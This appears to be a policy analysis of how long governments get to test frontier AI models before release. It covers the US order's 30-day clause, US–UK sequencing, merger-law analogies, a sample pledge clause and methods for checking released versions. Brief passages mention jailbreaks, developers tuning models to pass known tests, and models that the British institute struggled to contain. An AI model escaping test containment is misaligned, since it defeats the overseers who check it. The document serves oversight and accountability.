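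**Further training** can affect almost anything, so it needs the whole short set of tests. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the same risk categories as the July one, but in simulated conversations about self-harm it did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not see the same problem in online trials and promised to keep monitoring after launch. If OpenAI had relied on the July tests because the name was the same, it might have missed the worse result. Customers of its coding product, Codex, were still using the July version, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were on sale at once. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported a set of safety tests for an update to two newer models, including tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals.

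A **silent update** needs the same tests as an announced one, but outsiders may not know to ask for them. They can rerun a short set of tests on the public product every month and look for sudden changes, though this won't show whether the developer altered the weights, the filters or the system prompt. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the old version after an update, so they can repeat earlier results and compare the two versions. A pledge could require developers to tell testers about every change, however small. Fixes that only tighten safeguards should be able to go live immediately, with testing afterwards, because waiting would leave customers with the known fault.

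For small updates, a pledge could borrow the Code's idea of a "similarly safe or safer" model, the status that lets a developer skip outside evaluators and six-monthly updates. The new version must pass the comparison of test scores and must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. Its safeguards count too, so an equally capable version with weaker filters may not qualify. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The older model in the comparison must have completed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. If that model later turns out not to be safe enough to compare against, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

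Small gains can still add up. Suppose a developer updates its model every month, each update raises the model's score on a hacking test by two points, and the pledge requires a new full test only when scores differ by more than three points. If testers compare each version with the one before, the score can rise by 12 points in six months without a full test. If they compare each version with the last one fully tested, the second update exceeds the limit and starts a new testing window.

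## A clause examined: the United States order of June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It contains one of the few government testing clauses that specify a number of days, and many news reports got either the number or the release event wrong.

An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not bind companies. In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order's official text, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under the framework, developers "would be able to":

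- ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to covered models "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" them "to other trusted partners"; and
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

### The clause phrase by phrase

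The phrase "would be able to" gives developers an option. A developer that shows the government nothing does not break the order, because it has made no commitment. A company that joins the framework may accept firmer terms, but the White House has not published them.

"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that hands over its model on Monday and releases it to partners on Tuesday complies with the wording. If the government's testers find a serious problem on day 30, they have no basis in the clause for requesting another week.

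The order counts the days back from the date on which developers "plan" to release the model, which may differ from the actual release date. Suppose a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October and gives the government access on 1 September. If a rival launches first and the developer moves its release up to 15 September, the testers get 14 days instead of the planned 30. If the developer delays the release to 1 November, it is unclear whether the testers keep their access through October.

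The relevant release is the one to "other trusted partners". "Other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner and gets access first. The law firm Fenwick reads the executive order this way in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, with access going to the government, then to trusted partners, and then to everyone else.

Which event counts as release can make a large difference to testing, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Partners got the model on 26 June 2026 and the public on 9 July. A full 30-day window before the partner release would have begun on 27 May, and one before the public release on 9 June. With the later window, government testers would still have had 13 days left when the first partners started using the model.

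Release to partners is a better event than general availability, but the order does not define "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no established criteria for the title and recommends that the government publish some. Without them, several ordinary cases are unclear:

- **A private preview.** A developer could give the model to ten business customers it chose without the government, and argue that they are not trusted partners and the window is still open.
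- **Outside evaluators.** If a group such as METR counts as a trusted partner, it comes after the government. If it doesn't, both can test at the same time.
- **A later group of partners.** Anthropic announced 150 more organisations for its Mythos preview on the day Trump signed the order. The clause does not specify whether a second group counts as a new release.
- **No partners at all.** A developer may go straight to a public launch. The sensible reading is that the public launch then counts, since any partner can use the model from that day, but the clause does not mention it.

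The clause applies only to "covered" models. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might therefore not be covered. The NSA can hardly measure a model without some access to it, and the order does not specify whether the days spent on that decision count toward the 30.

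The order also does not specify which version of a model developers should share. Developers can ask about models "under development", so an early checkpoint would satisfy the wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. That is good advice about which version to share, but it fits poorly with the event the order counts as release. If partners get a model two months before the public does, the version closest to public release may not exist until long after the government's window has closed.

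Finally, giving testers access to a model does not commit a developer to wait for their results. Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that the drafters added this disclaimer because they expected critics to call the process a back-door licensing scheme. If testers discover on day 29 that a model can shut down a power grid, nothing in the section stops the developer from releasing it the next day. Two weeks before the signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the draft would put off deciding what to do if vetting went badly.

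The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, so the government can still use other powers to stop a release, as it did ten days later.

### What the news reports got wrong

An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) described vetting models "for up to a month before their public release", which is right about the maximum but wrong to measure it from public release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* got both wrong, reporting that the government would have exclusive access for 30 days before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, treated the 30-day limit on access as something like a deadline for companies to submit their models.

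The officials who spoke to WIRED may have been describing what they expected to happen in practice. But anyone who judges a developer by these reports could accuse it of breaking a rule that doesn't exist, for example by giving the government ten days of access, or could miss a real problem, such as a release to partners before the government had seen the model. Law and lobbying firms generally read the clause more carefully. The law firm DWT (2026) describes optional access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners.

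### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft. Its access clause is the same as the final one except that the maximum is 90 days. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The only other notable change BGR found was that the final order added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

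AI companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the draft's 90-day review would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry, WIRED reports. According to Gizmodo, Sacks also told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could help China catch up, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. Trump made the point about China in public. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source with a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

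On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged Trump to sign and asked for more oversight. Officials worried that models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 could help attackers break into critical infrastructure. According to WIRED, executives at several of the largest AI companies also said their models were only getting more powerful, so the White House couldn't postpone an order forever. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, helped revive the order. Trump approved the 30-day version on the evening of 1 June because he thought it had enough support from industry.

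Some officials had wanted testing to be mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and the voluntary framework.

Cutting the maximum from 90 days to 30 took no guaranteed time from testers, because neither version guaranteed any. The cut still matters if companies feel pressured to take part, since the maximum can then become the length the government expects. The fear that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory helps explain the industry's interest in the number. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same.

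| Maximum | Business days, before public holidays | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 calendar days | 10 | Sought by some in industry |
| 30 calendar days | 20 to 22 | Signed order |
| 90 calendar days | 64 or 65 | Unsigned May draft |

The reported arguments over the 30-day figure were about China, the burden on companies and the risk of mandatory rules, not how long tests take. Another government should therefore treat the figure as a political compromise, not an estimate of the time testers need, even though 30 days happens to include the 20 business days that the EU's Code gives as an example.

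### The agreements with the US testing centre

The order added to an existing arrangement in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested frontier models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models available for pre-deployment testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced agreements with more developers.

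The accounts of these agreements are no more precise about timing than the early pledges. The James Madison Institute and Lawfare refer to testing before deployment, while the accounting firm EY refers to "prerelease access". None of them gives a number of days, specifies a model version or defines deployment or release. Under those descriptions, a developer that gave CAISI access the day before a public launch would have kept its agreement, even if partners had already been using the model for two months.

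The order is more precise than the agreements because it sets a number of days and uses an earlier event, but the agreements have the advantage that a named developer has agreed to something. In May, the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier suggested a middle course in which developers would share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI "a few weeks" before public release. The James Madison Institute supported this as an alternative to new rules. Testers would have more than a day, but partners could still get access first.

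Assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, according to DWT. If CAISI needs two weeks for its own tests, it is unclear whether those weeks count toward the government's 30 days or come before them. Outsiders may also find it harder to learn when a test took place. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, asks the White House about reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

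By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). That makes it even harder to distinguish the centre's testing from the White House's own review.

### The framework that nobody published

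A developer would expect the framework to supply the terms the order leaves out. The agencies had until 1 August to design it. Two days later a White House official said they had met the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

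The order classifies the process for measuring cyber abilities but not the framework. The official replied that the administration had no duty to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests than for the timing, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do badly on them. Nobody would gain much from knowing whether the government gets 10 days or 30.

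Several people briefed on the White House meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The government would review models for 30 days before release, keeping them in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. "Employees" would have limited access. This is a security measure if the word refers to government staff, but if it refers to the developer's staff, the framework also restricts internal use, which the order does not mention.

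The framework excludes open models, and so doesn't cover the one kind of release that a developer can't reverse. It also places no restrictions on these models after release. A developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but it would give up much of its control over who used the model and how.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the government, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group wanted information about the framework, its legal authority and the companies taking part. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November the administration refused to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*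 reports. So outsiders still can't tell whether participating developers have promised a minimum number of days.

### Which launches moved in 2026

The government took its strongest action of 2026 through export controls, not the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both models off the market.

Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On 26 June it began a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the public got GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days later than planned. These details are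 in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

This launch did not closely follow the order's sequence. Under the order, the government's role ends when partners get the model, and no conditions apply to the public launch that follows. With GPT-5.6, the government was still deciding about the public launch while partners were using the models, and the date that moved was the one for general availability. The number of days its testers had before 26 June is not public.

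The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the administration has created a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The GPT-5.6 launch partly supports this, because OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's products off the market and would have found a request to delay hard to refuse. But one request and one use of export controls don't establish that every developer needs approval, and the think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It is safer to conclude that the disclaimer in section 3 does not guarantee that a developer can launch on its planned date.

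There is less evidence about later models. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but this doesn't show how long the government had it. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only some American organisations could use it, and the company said it was working with the government to expand access at home and abroad. This suggests that the government affected when some partners got the model, but doesn't show by how many days.

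That month, a senior official said it had been US policy to review "every new frontier model that comes out" before partners get it. If so, American testers have had some time with each of the autumn's leading models, but there still appears to be no published start date for any of that testing. By comparison, SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives the dates when its access began, when the settings changed and when it delivered its findings. The US government could publish the same three dates without revealing anything about its tests.

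### American testers before British ones

The official was defending a White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by Politico on 24 September, not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

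The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official also gave as a reason that OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies".

One reading of the June order already implies this sequence. If a foreign government's institute is a "trusted partner", the order places it after the US government. If it is not, the order does not cover it. In May, Axios had reported questions in the industry about whether 90 days of American access would prevent developers from sharing models with allies that wanted to run their own tests.

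Suppose a developer has a candidate model ready on Monday 1 February 2027 and plans to release it to partners 30 days later, on Wednesday 3 March. If both governments start testing on 1 February, each gets 30 days. If the Americans go first, each day before the British start either shortens British testing by a day or delays the release by a day.

| Days the US tests alone | British access begins | British days if the release stays on 3 March | Release date if Britain also gets 30 days |
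|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February | 30 | 3 March |
| 10 | 11 February | 20 | 13 March |
| 20 | 21 February | 10 | 23 March |
| 30 | 3 March | 0 | 2 April |

The loss of useful time is larger than the table shows, because some tasks take as long in a short window as in a long one. After 20 days of American testing, the British team would have seven business days before 3 March. If set-up took two of those days and writing the report took three, only two would be left for tests.

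If the US and Britain each used a full 30 days, one after the other, testing would take 60 days. A third government with its own 30 days would bring the total to 90. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1, so testing of one model could still be under way when the developer wanted to launch the next. Under the May draft, 90 days for the US and 30 for Britain would have added up to about four months.

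Developers have a reason to keep the launch date and shorten the second team's time, since they lose no sales by doing so, and the British institute has no legal power to stop them. A promise of 30 days to each of two governments therefore needs to specify whether the periods overlap.

There is a case for letting one government test first. Every extra team is another possible source of leaks, and the American agencies may need time to repair flaws that the model finds in their systems. The British institute also had trouble containing models in its tests that summer. Testing in sequence could also spare the British team from repeating tests, if the Americans shared their results.

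But the order makes the American cyber benchmarks classified, so sharing detailed results may be difficult. Two teams that start together can also check each other's findings in time to fix any faults. A five-day head start would give the Americans some time to protect their systems and leave Britain 25 of the 30 days. Making the British wait for the whole American review is harder to justify, especially if private companies already have the model.

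On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times, American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The Straits Times describes the original request as a ban on sharing models before release, while Politico described a ban until American testing was finished. Under Politico's version, the British could still have tested before release if the Americans finished early. The reported reversal also doesn't settle whether British testers can now start on the same day as the Americans. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published two days after the Telegraph's report, still listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions that the secret framework leaves open.

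## Writing the clause and checking that it was kept

### Six 30-day pledges on one calendar

In a hypothetical launch, training ends on day 0. The developer plans to give partners a limited preview on day 30, make the final version on day 50, open the model to everyone on day 70 and publish its weights on day 160. The table shows how six pledges that all include "30 days" would affect that plan.

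| Pledge | Testing starts | Days of testing before partners get the model | Days with the final version before the public launch | Public launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 days before partner access | Day 0 | 30 | 0 | Day 70 |
| At least 30 days before general availability | Day 40 | 0 | Up to 20 | Day 70 |
| At least 30 days before weight publication | Day 130 | 0 | 0 | Day 70 |
| At least 30 days with the final version before general availability | Day 50 | 0 | 30 | Day 80 |
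| At least 30 days with the final version before partner access | Day 50 | 30 | 30 | Day 80 at the earliest |
| Up to 30 days before partner access | As late as day 29 | As few as 1 | 0 | Day 70 |

Suppose Country A pledges to test for at least 30 days before partner access, and Country B pledges to test for at least 30 days before general availability. Both can announce 30 days of testing before release, but their testing periods don't overlap. Country A's testers finish on day 30, and Country B's start on day 40, when partners have already had the model for ten days.

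Neither country's pledge is simply stricter than the other's. If the model has a fault that could damage partners' systems, only Country A's testers can find it in time. But they never see the version the public will use, because the developer makes that version 20 days after their testing ends. Country B's testers can spend 20 days with the public version if the developer hands it over on day 50.

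The comparison also depends on the launch plan. If the developer drops the preview, the public launch on day 70 becomes the first outside access, and both countries start testing on day 40. Anyone comparing two pledges should therefore apply both to a launch with a preview and to one without. The useful figures are how long testers have before the first outside user gets access and how long they have with the final version.

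A pledge that covers only weight publication looks worst on this calendar. Testing starts on day 130, when partners have already been using the model for 100 days and it has been in open use for 60. A testing window that late makes sense as a second window but not as the only one.

Requiring testing of the final version delays the public launch by ten days, to day 80. Requiring that testing before partner access also delays partners by 50 days, from day 30 to day 80, and the developer loses the chance to use what it learns from the preview to improve the final version.

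### When the days start, pause and run out

Two people can count the days differently even when a clause specifies the event and the version. For example, a developer might send testers their login details on day 0 but not get the accounts working until day 6. American law has dealt with this kind of problem since the 1970s in its waiting periods for company mergers and new chemicals.

Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days. According to FTC guidance (2017), the wait normally starts when both agencies have complete filings from the buyer and the seller. An incomplete filing may "bounce", and the wait doesn't start until the company has fixed it. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the wait runs to the next business day.

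An agency that needs more information can issue a "second request" before the 30 days are up, which extends the waiting period until 30 days after the companies have answered. In an example from eCFR's *Transmittal Rules*, the online text of the merger regulations, both companies receive requests on day 26. One answers on day 35 and the other on day 44, so the wait ends on day 74. Companies that answer slowly lengthen their own wait without reducing the agency's time to review the answers.

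The rules also protect companies. An informal question doesn't extend the wait, and the two agencies can't both send a second request to the same company.

A testing pledge could copy most of this. The testing window would start when testers confirm that their access works and pause while access is broken. Only a written request could extend it. If several governments test the same model, they could agree on one joint extension so that the developer doesn't face a series of them.

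Merger clearance also lapses if the companies don't complete the deal within a year. Test results probably go out of date faster, because new tools can make an old model more capable. If a developer keeps a tested model unreleased for six months, testers should at least repeat a short set of tests.

For new chemicals, manufacturers must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before production. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) sets out how the days run:

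- The 90 days start when EPA receives a complete notice, and EPA can extend them to 180 for good cause.
- If EPA finds during the review that the notice was incomplete, the count restarts at day 1 once the manufacturer has completed it.
- EPA may also treat a notice as incomplete if the manufacturer later sends information that it had, or could reasonably have found, at the start.
- A manufacturer that disagrees has ten days to object, and EPA has ten days to reply.
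- A manufacturer can pause the review, but only if EPA agrees.

The rule on late information would suit AI testing well. A developer that knows of a serious weakness, or has a more capable version ready, shouldn't be able to reveal it in the last week and still launch on time. The developer would also need a quick way to object, since testers who wanted more days could exaggerate a minor gap in their access.

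The two laws differ most in what happens when time runs out. If neither agency issues a second request within 30 days, the merging companies may complete their deal. Chemicals review worked in a similar way until 2016. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that before then the agency let about 80% of submissions go to market without a formal decision on their risks. Since 2016 every new chemical has needed a decision before production can start. If EPA is late, it may have to refund the fee, but the manufacturer still has to wait.

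In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of cases, and GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) repeats that figure. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, counted 416 of 453 chemicals past the limit on 28 May 2026, including 307 that had waited for more than a year. The wider backlog, which includes applications for exemptions, fell only from 584 in January to 571 on 1 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

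The trade group wants faster reviews, but EPA doesn't cause all the delay. In April 2025, EPA was waiting for manufacturers to send information or sign an order on 136 of the 427 open notices. Late information also creates extra work. Of the 258 risk assessments that EPA completed between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 added to earlier ones, often because a manufacturer had sent new information.

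Manufacturers told GAO that delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. Long waits could do the same for older AI models.

For a voluntary pledge that relies on small testing teams, the merger model is the better starting point. Under it, the developer may launch when the window ends unless the testers have asked for an extension. Making developers wait for a decision would give testers more power, but it could turn 20 days into an indefinite delay whenever the testing institute was short of staff. A government that wants such a rule should first hire enough staff to make decisions on time.

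### A sample clause

The clause below counts from the first outside user and uses 20 business days, for reasons given in earlier sections. Bold text marks the choices a drafter could make differently.

1. The developer will not give a new frontier model to **any outside user, paying or not,** until the testing window has ended. Someone whose main task is to test the model for faults or dangerous abilities is not an outside user.
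2. The window lasts **at least 20 business days**. It starts when the testers confirm that everything on an agreed access list works, and it stops while anything on the list doesn't. The testers may extend it **once, by up to 10 business days**, if they explain in writing what they have found and why they need the time.
3. At the start, the developer gives the testers **a version it would be willing to release**, with and without its safeguards. It changes nothing in the model or its safeguards during **the last five business days** before release.
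4. If the developer changes the model, safeguards, system prompt or tools after testing has started, the testers **repeat a short, agreed set of tests** before users get the change. A new full window starts if the changed version is more dangerous than **the last fully tested version** by more than an agreed margin.
5. Publishing the weights is **a separate release event**, with its own window of at least 20 business days. The testers receive the exact files and may train them further.
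6. **A named official outside the company** may allow earlier access in writing if waiting would expose people to serious and immediate harm. The permission covers named users for **at most 14 days** while testing continues, and it never covers weight publication. A change that only tightens safeguards may go live at once, with tests afterwards.
7. Within five business days of release, **the developer and the testers each publish** the dates of access, the date of first outside use and the version tested. The testers do not need the developer's approval.

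This clause doesn't have to move any of the developer's dates on the invented calendar. Partners get the model on day 30, so testers need working access by day 2 to have 20 business days with it first (28 calendar days if there are no holidays). The developer has to settle the partners' version by day 23. The final version arrives on day 50, which leaves plenty of time for the short tests before the public launch on day 70. Testing of the weights starts by day 132. If the short tests show that the final version has become much better at hacking, a new full testing window moves the public launch to day 78.

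Each choice would constrain a developer more on a tighter schedule. Under the chosen **release event**, a developer that wanted to show the model to partners on day 5 would have to wait until day 28, even if it gave testers access on day 0.

The minimum testing period can cost a developer four weeks of sales if the model is otherwise ready. Because the testers may extend that period, a cautious developer has to plan for 30 business days, or six weeks.

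The rules on the **version** cost the developer its last week of improvements. Handing over a version without safeguards also adds a security risk.

**Retesting after changes** is probably the most annoying part for a company that edits its system prompt every week. Automated tests can handle most of the retesting, but developers may learn to do well on them without making the model safer. Keeping the tests private or changing them regularly makes that harder.

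Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose a lighter system that matches the duty to the kind of change:

- A large change in ability or in how often the model refuses harmful requests, or a new dangerous ability, leads to a full evaluation.
- A measurable but smaller drift in behaviour leads to an update of the model's documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool leads to an entry in a log by a fixed deadline.

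Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, so a pledge would have to set its own. The log makes sense for minor edits to a product already on sale. But customers may get a harmful change before anyone has tested it, so the sample clause requires the short tests first.

The **separate window for weights** can delay publication by four weeks and increases the risk of a leak, since testers hold the files.

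Without an **emergency exception**, a model that could find a flaw attackers were already using might go unreleased for four weeks. But an exception can easily become a loophole, because a developer racing a rival will always feel that its launch is urgent. The sample clause therefore requires a risk of serious harm and leaves the decision to an official outside the company. That official could still grant permission too readily under political pressure, so the pledge should also require each decision and its reasons to be published. Merger law has similar safeguards. Companies can ask to end their waiting period early, but both agencies have to agree, and the FTC publishes each approval.

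### Ways to keep the clause in form only

A developer could follow the wording of a clause and still give testers little useful time. Most ways of doing this leave signs that testers or outsiders can look for.

| Method | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a launch | The developer calls its first customers "testers" | They use the model for their ordinary work and have no testing tasks |
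| Late access | The developer sends an invitation on time, but the accounts don't work | A gap between the invitation and the testers' first successful run |
| Broken or restricted access | The model is often offline, or testers can send only a few requests an hour | Interruptions in the access log, and far fewer completed runs than planned |
| A weaker version | Testers get a smaller or less trained model | The released model does much better on the same tasks under the same conditions |
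| Weaker safeguards after testing | The developer loosens a filter on launch day | The weights are identical, but the model refuses fewer harmful requests |
| Special treatment of testers | The developer recognises the testers' accounts and sends them a safer version | Anonymous accounts get noticeably different answers |
| Many small updates | Each monthly update stays just below the limit for a new test | The current version is far from the last fully tested one |

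None of these signs proves bad faith. Servers fail, and a model may do better after release than in testing because the testers set it up badly. A sign should lead to a request for records, and a finding of breach should depend on what the records show.

Small updates are the hardest to judge, because regular improvements are normal. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name "deepseek-chat" for a series of models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. DeepSeek published these changes, so it was not hiding them, but a pledge that applied only to new product names might have required only one test for the whole series.

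The check with anonymous accounts may also break the developer's terms of service. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined either restrict benchmarking or have broader rules against building competing products that could cover it. A pledge should therefore explicitly allow evaluators to test the public product through ordinary accounts after launch.

### Records of dates and versions

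Four kinds of record would settle most disputes about whether a developer kept the clause.

The developer and the testers should each keep a dated access log that records the testers' first successful request, every interruption and the last request. If the developer's log shows 20 days of access and the testers' log shows error messages on six of them, the clause was not kept.

The date of first outside use should be the date of the first request from an account that belongs to neither the developer nor an evaluator. A contract or press release is weaker evidence, because customers may start before or after the date on it. For published weights, the equivalent is when the files first became available for download.

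**The evaluator's own statement** should say when access worked, which versions the evaluator received, what was missing and whether there was enough time to reach a conclusion. Evaluators need the right to publish this themselves, since a developer that approves every word can leave out an awkward date. Separate statements from the developer and the evaluator can also reveal disagreements, such as the one over whether METR had 15 days or three weeks with o3.

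Comparing a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the tested version with one of the released version would show whether the two are the same. The developer can publish a hash without revealing the weights. Replicate, a company that hosts models for others, already identifies each version this way and keeps old versions available, according to Abraham and Bucknall. But none of the nine developers they examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on sale was the one in its safety report. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version of Claude Opus 4.7 that customers could also use.

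The developer should file the hash before it sees the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an audit procedure in which the developer sees the audit data before it commits to a model. In AI testing, that order would let a developer train the model to pass and then file the hash of the trained version.

### What a fingerprint cannot show

A hash shows whether two versions differ, but to judge by how much, testers need to compare behaviour or use another kind of fingerprint. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses fingerprints that are similar for similar models, and suggests that developers could deposit them with a trusted third party, which would compare them in a dispute.

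A hash also covers only the files that went into it. A hash of the weights stays the same when the developer removes a filter or rewrites the system prompt. The developer could hash the filter and system prompt too, but different customers may get different settings, so one product could need many hashes.

Most importantly, a hash doesn't prove which model is answering customers. A developer could publish the hash of the tested version and run a different version on its servers. Users see only the answers and whatever label the developer attaches to them.

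The label that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system behind them is not reliable enough for an outsider to match a test report to the product on sale. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names from March to May 2026. Even the name with the fewest labels, a dated version of GPT-4o that customers would expect to stay fixed, returned 37 different ones. This doesn't show that the model itself changed, because new hardware or software could also alter the label, and OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it covers.

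Evaluators can also check a model's behaviour without the developer's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method in which the checker collects many very short answers to fixed prompts from a trusted copy of the model. The checker then sends the same prompts to the public service and measures how much the pattern of answers differs. Evaluators could collect the first set of answers during the testing window and repeat the prompts every week after launch.

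This would work best for catching accidental or routine changes. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that normal variation on a company's servers can look like a change of model, and that a developer who recognises the prompts can tune a new version to give the old answers. Evaluators can make their prompts harder to spot by sending them from many ordinary accounts, but a determined developer may still recognise some.

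Stronger proof requires the developer's cooperation. The developer could run the model in a protected part of its hardware that signs each answer and ties it to a particular version and its settings. This would catch even a deliberate switch, unless the developer controlled the whole signing system. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it would take special hardware and a lot of engineering at commercial scale. A cheaper option is to let an auditor visit without notice and recalculate the hash on the servers customers are using, although the visit would prove only what was running that day.
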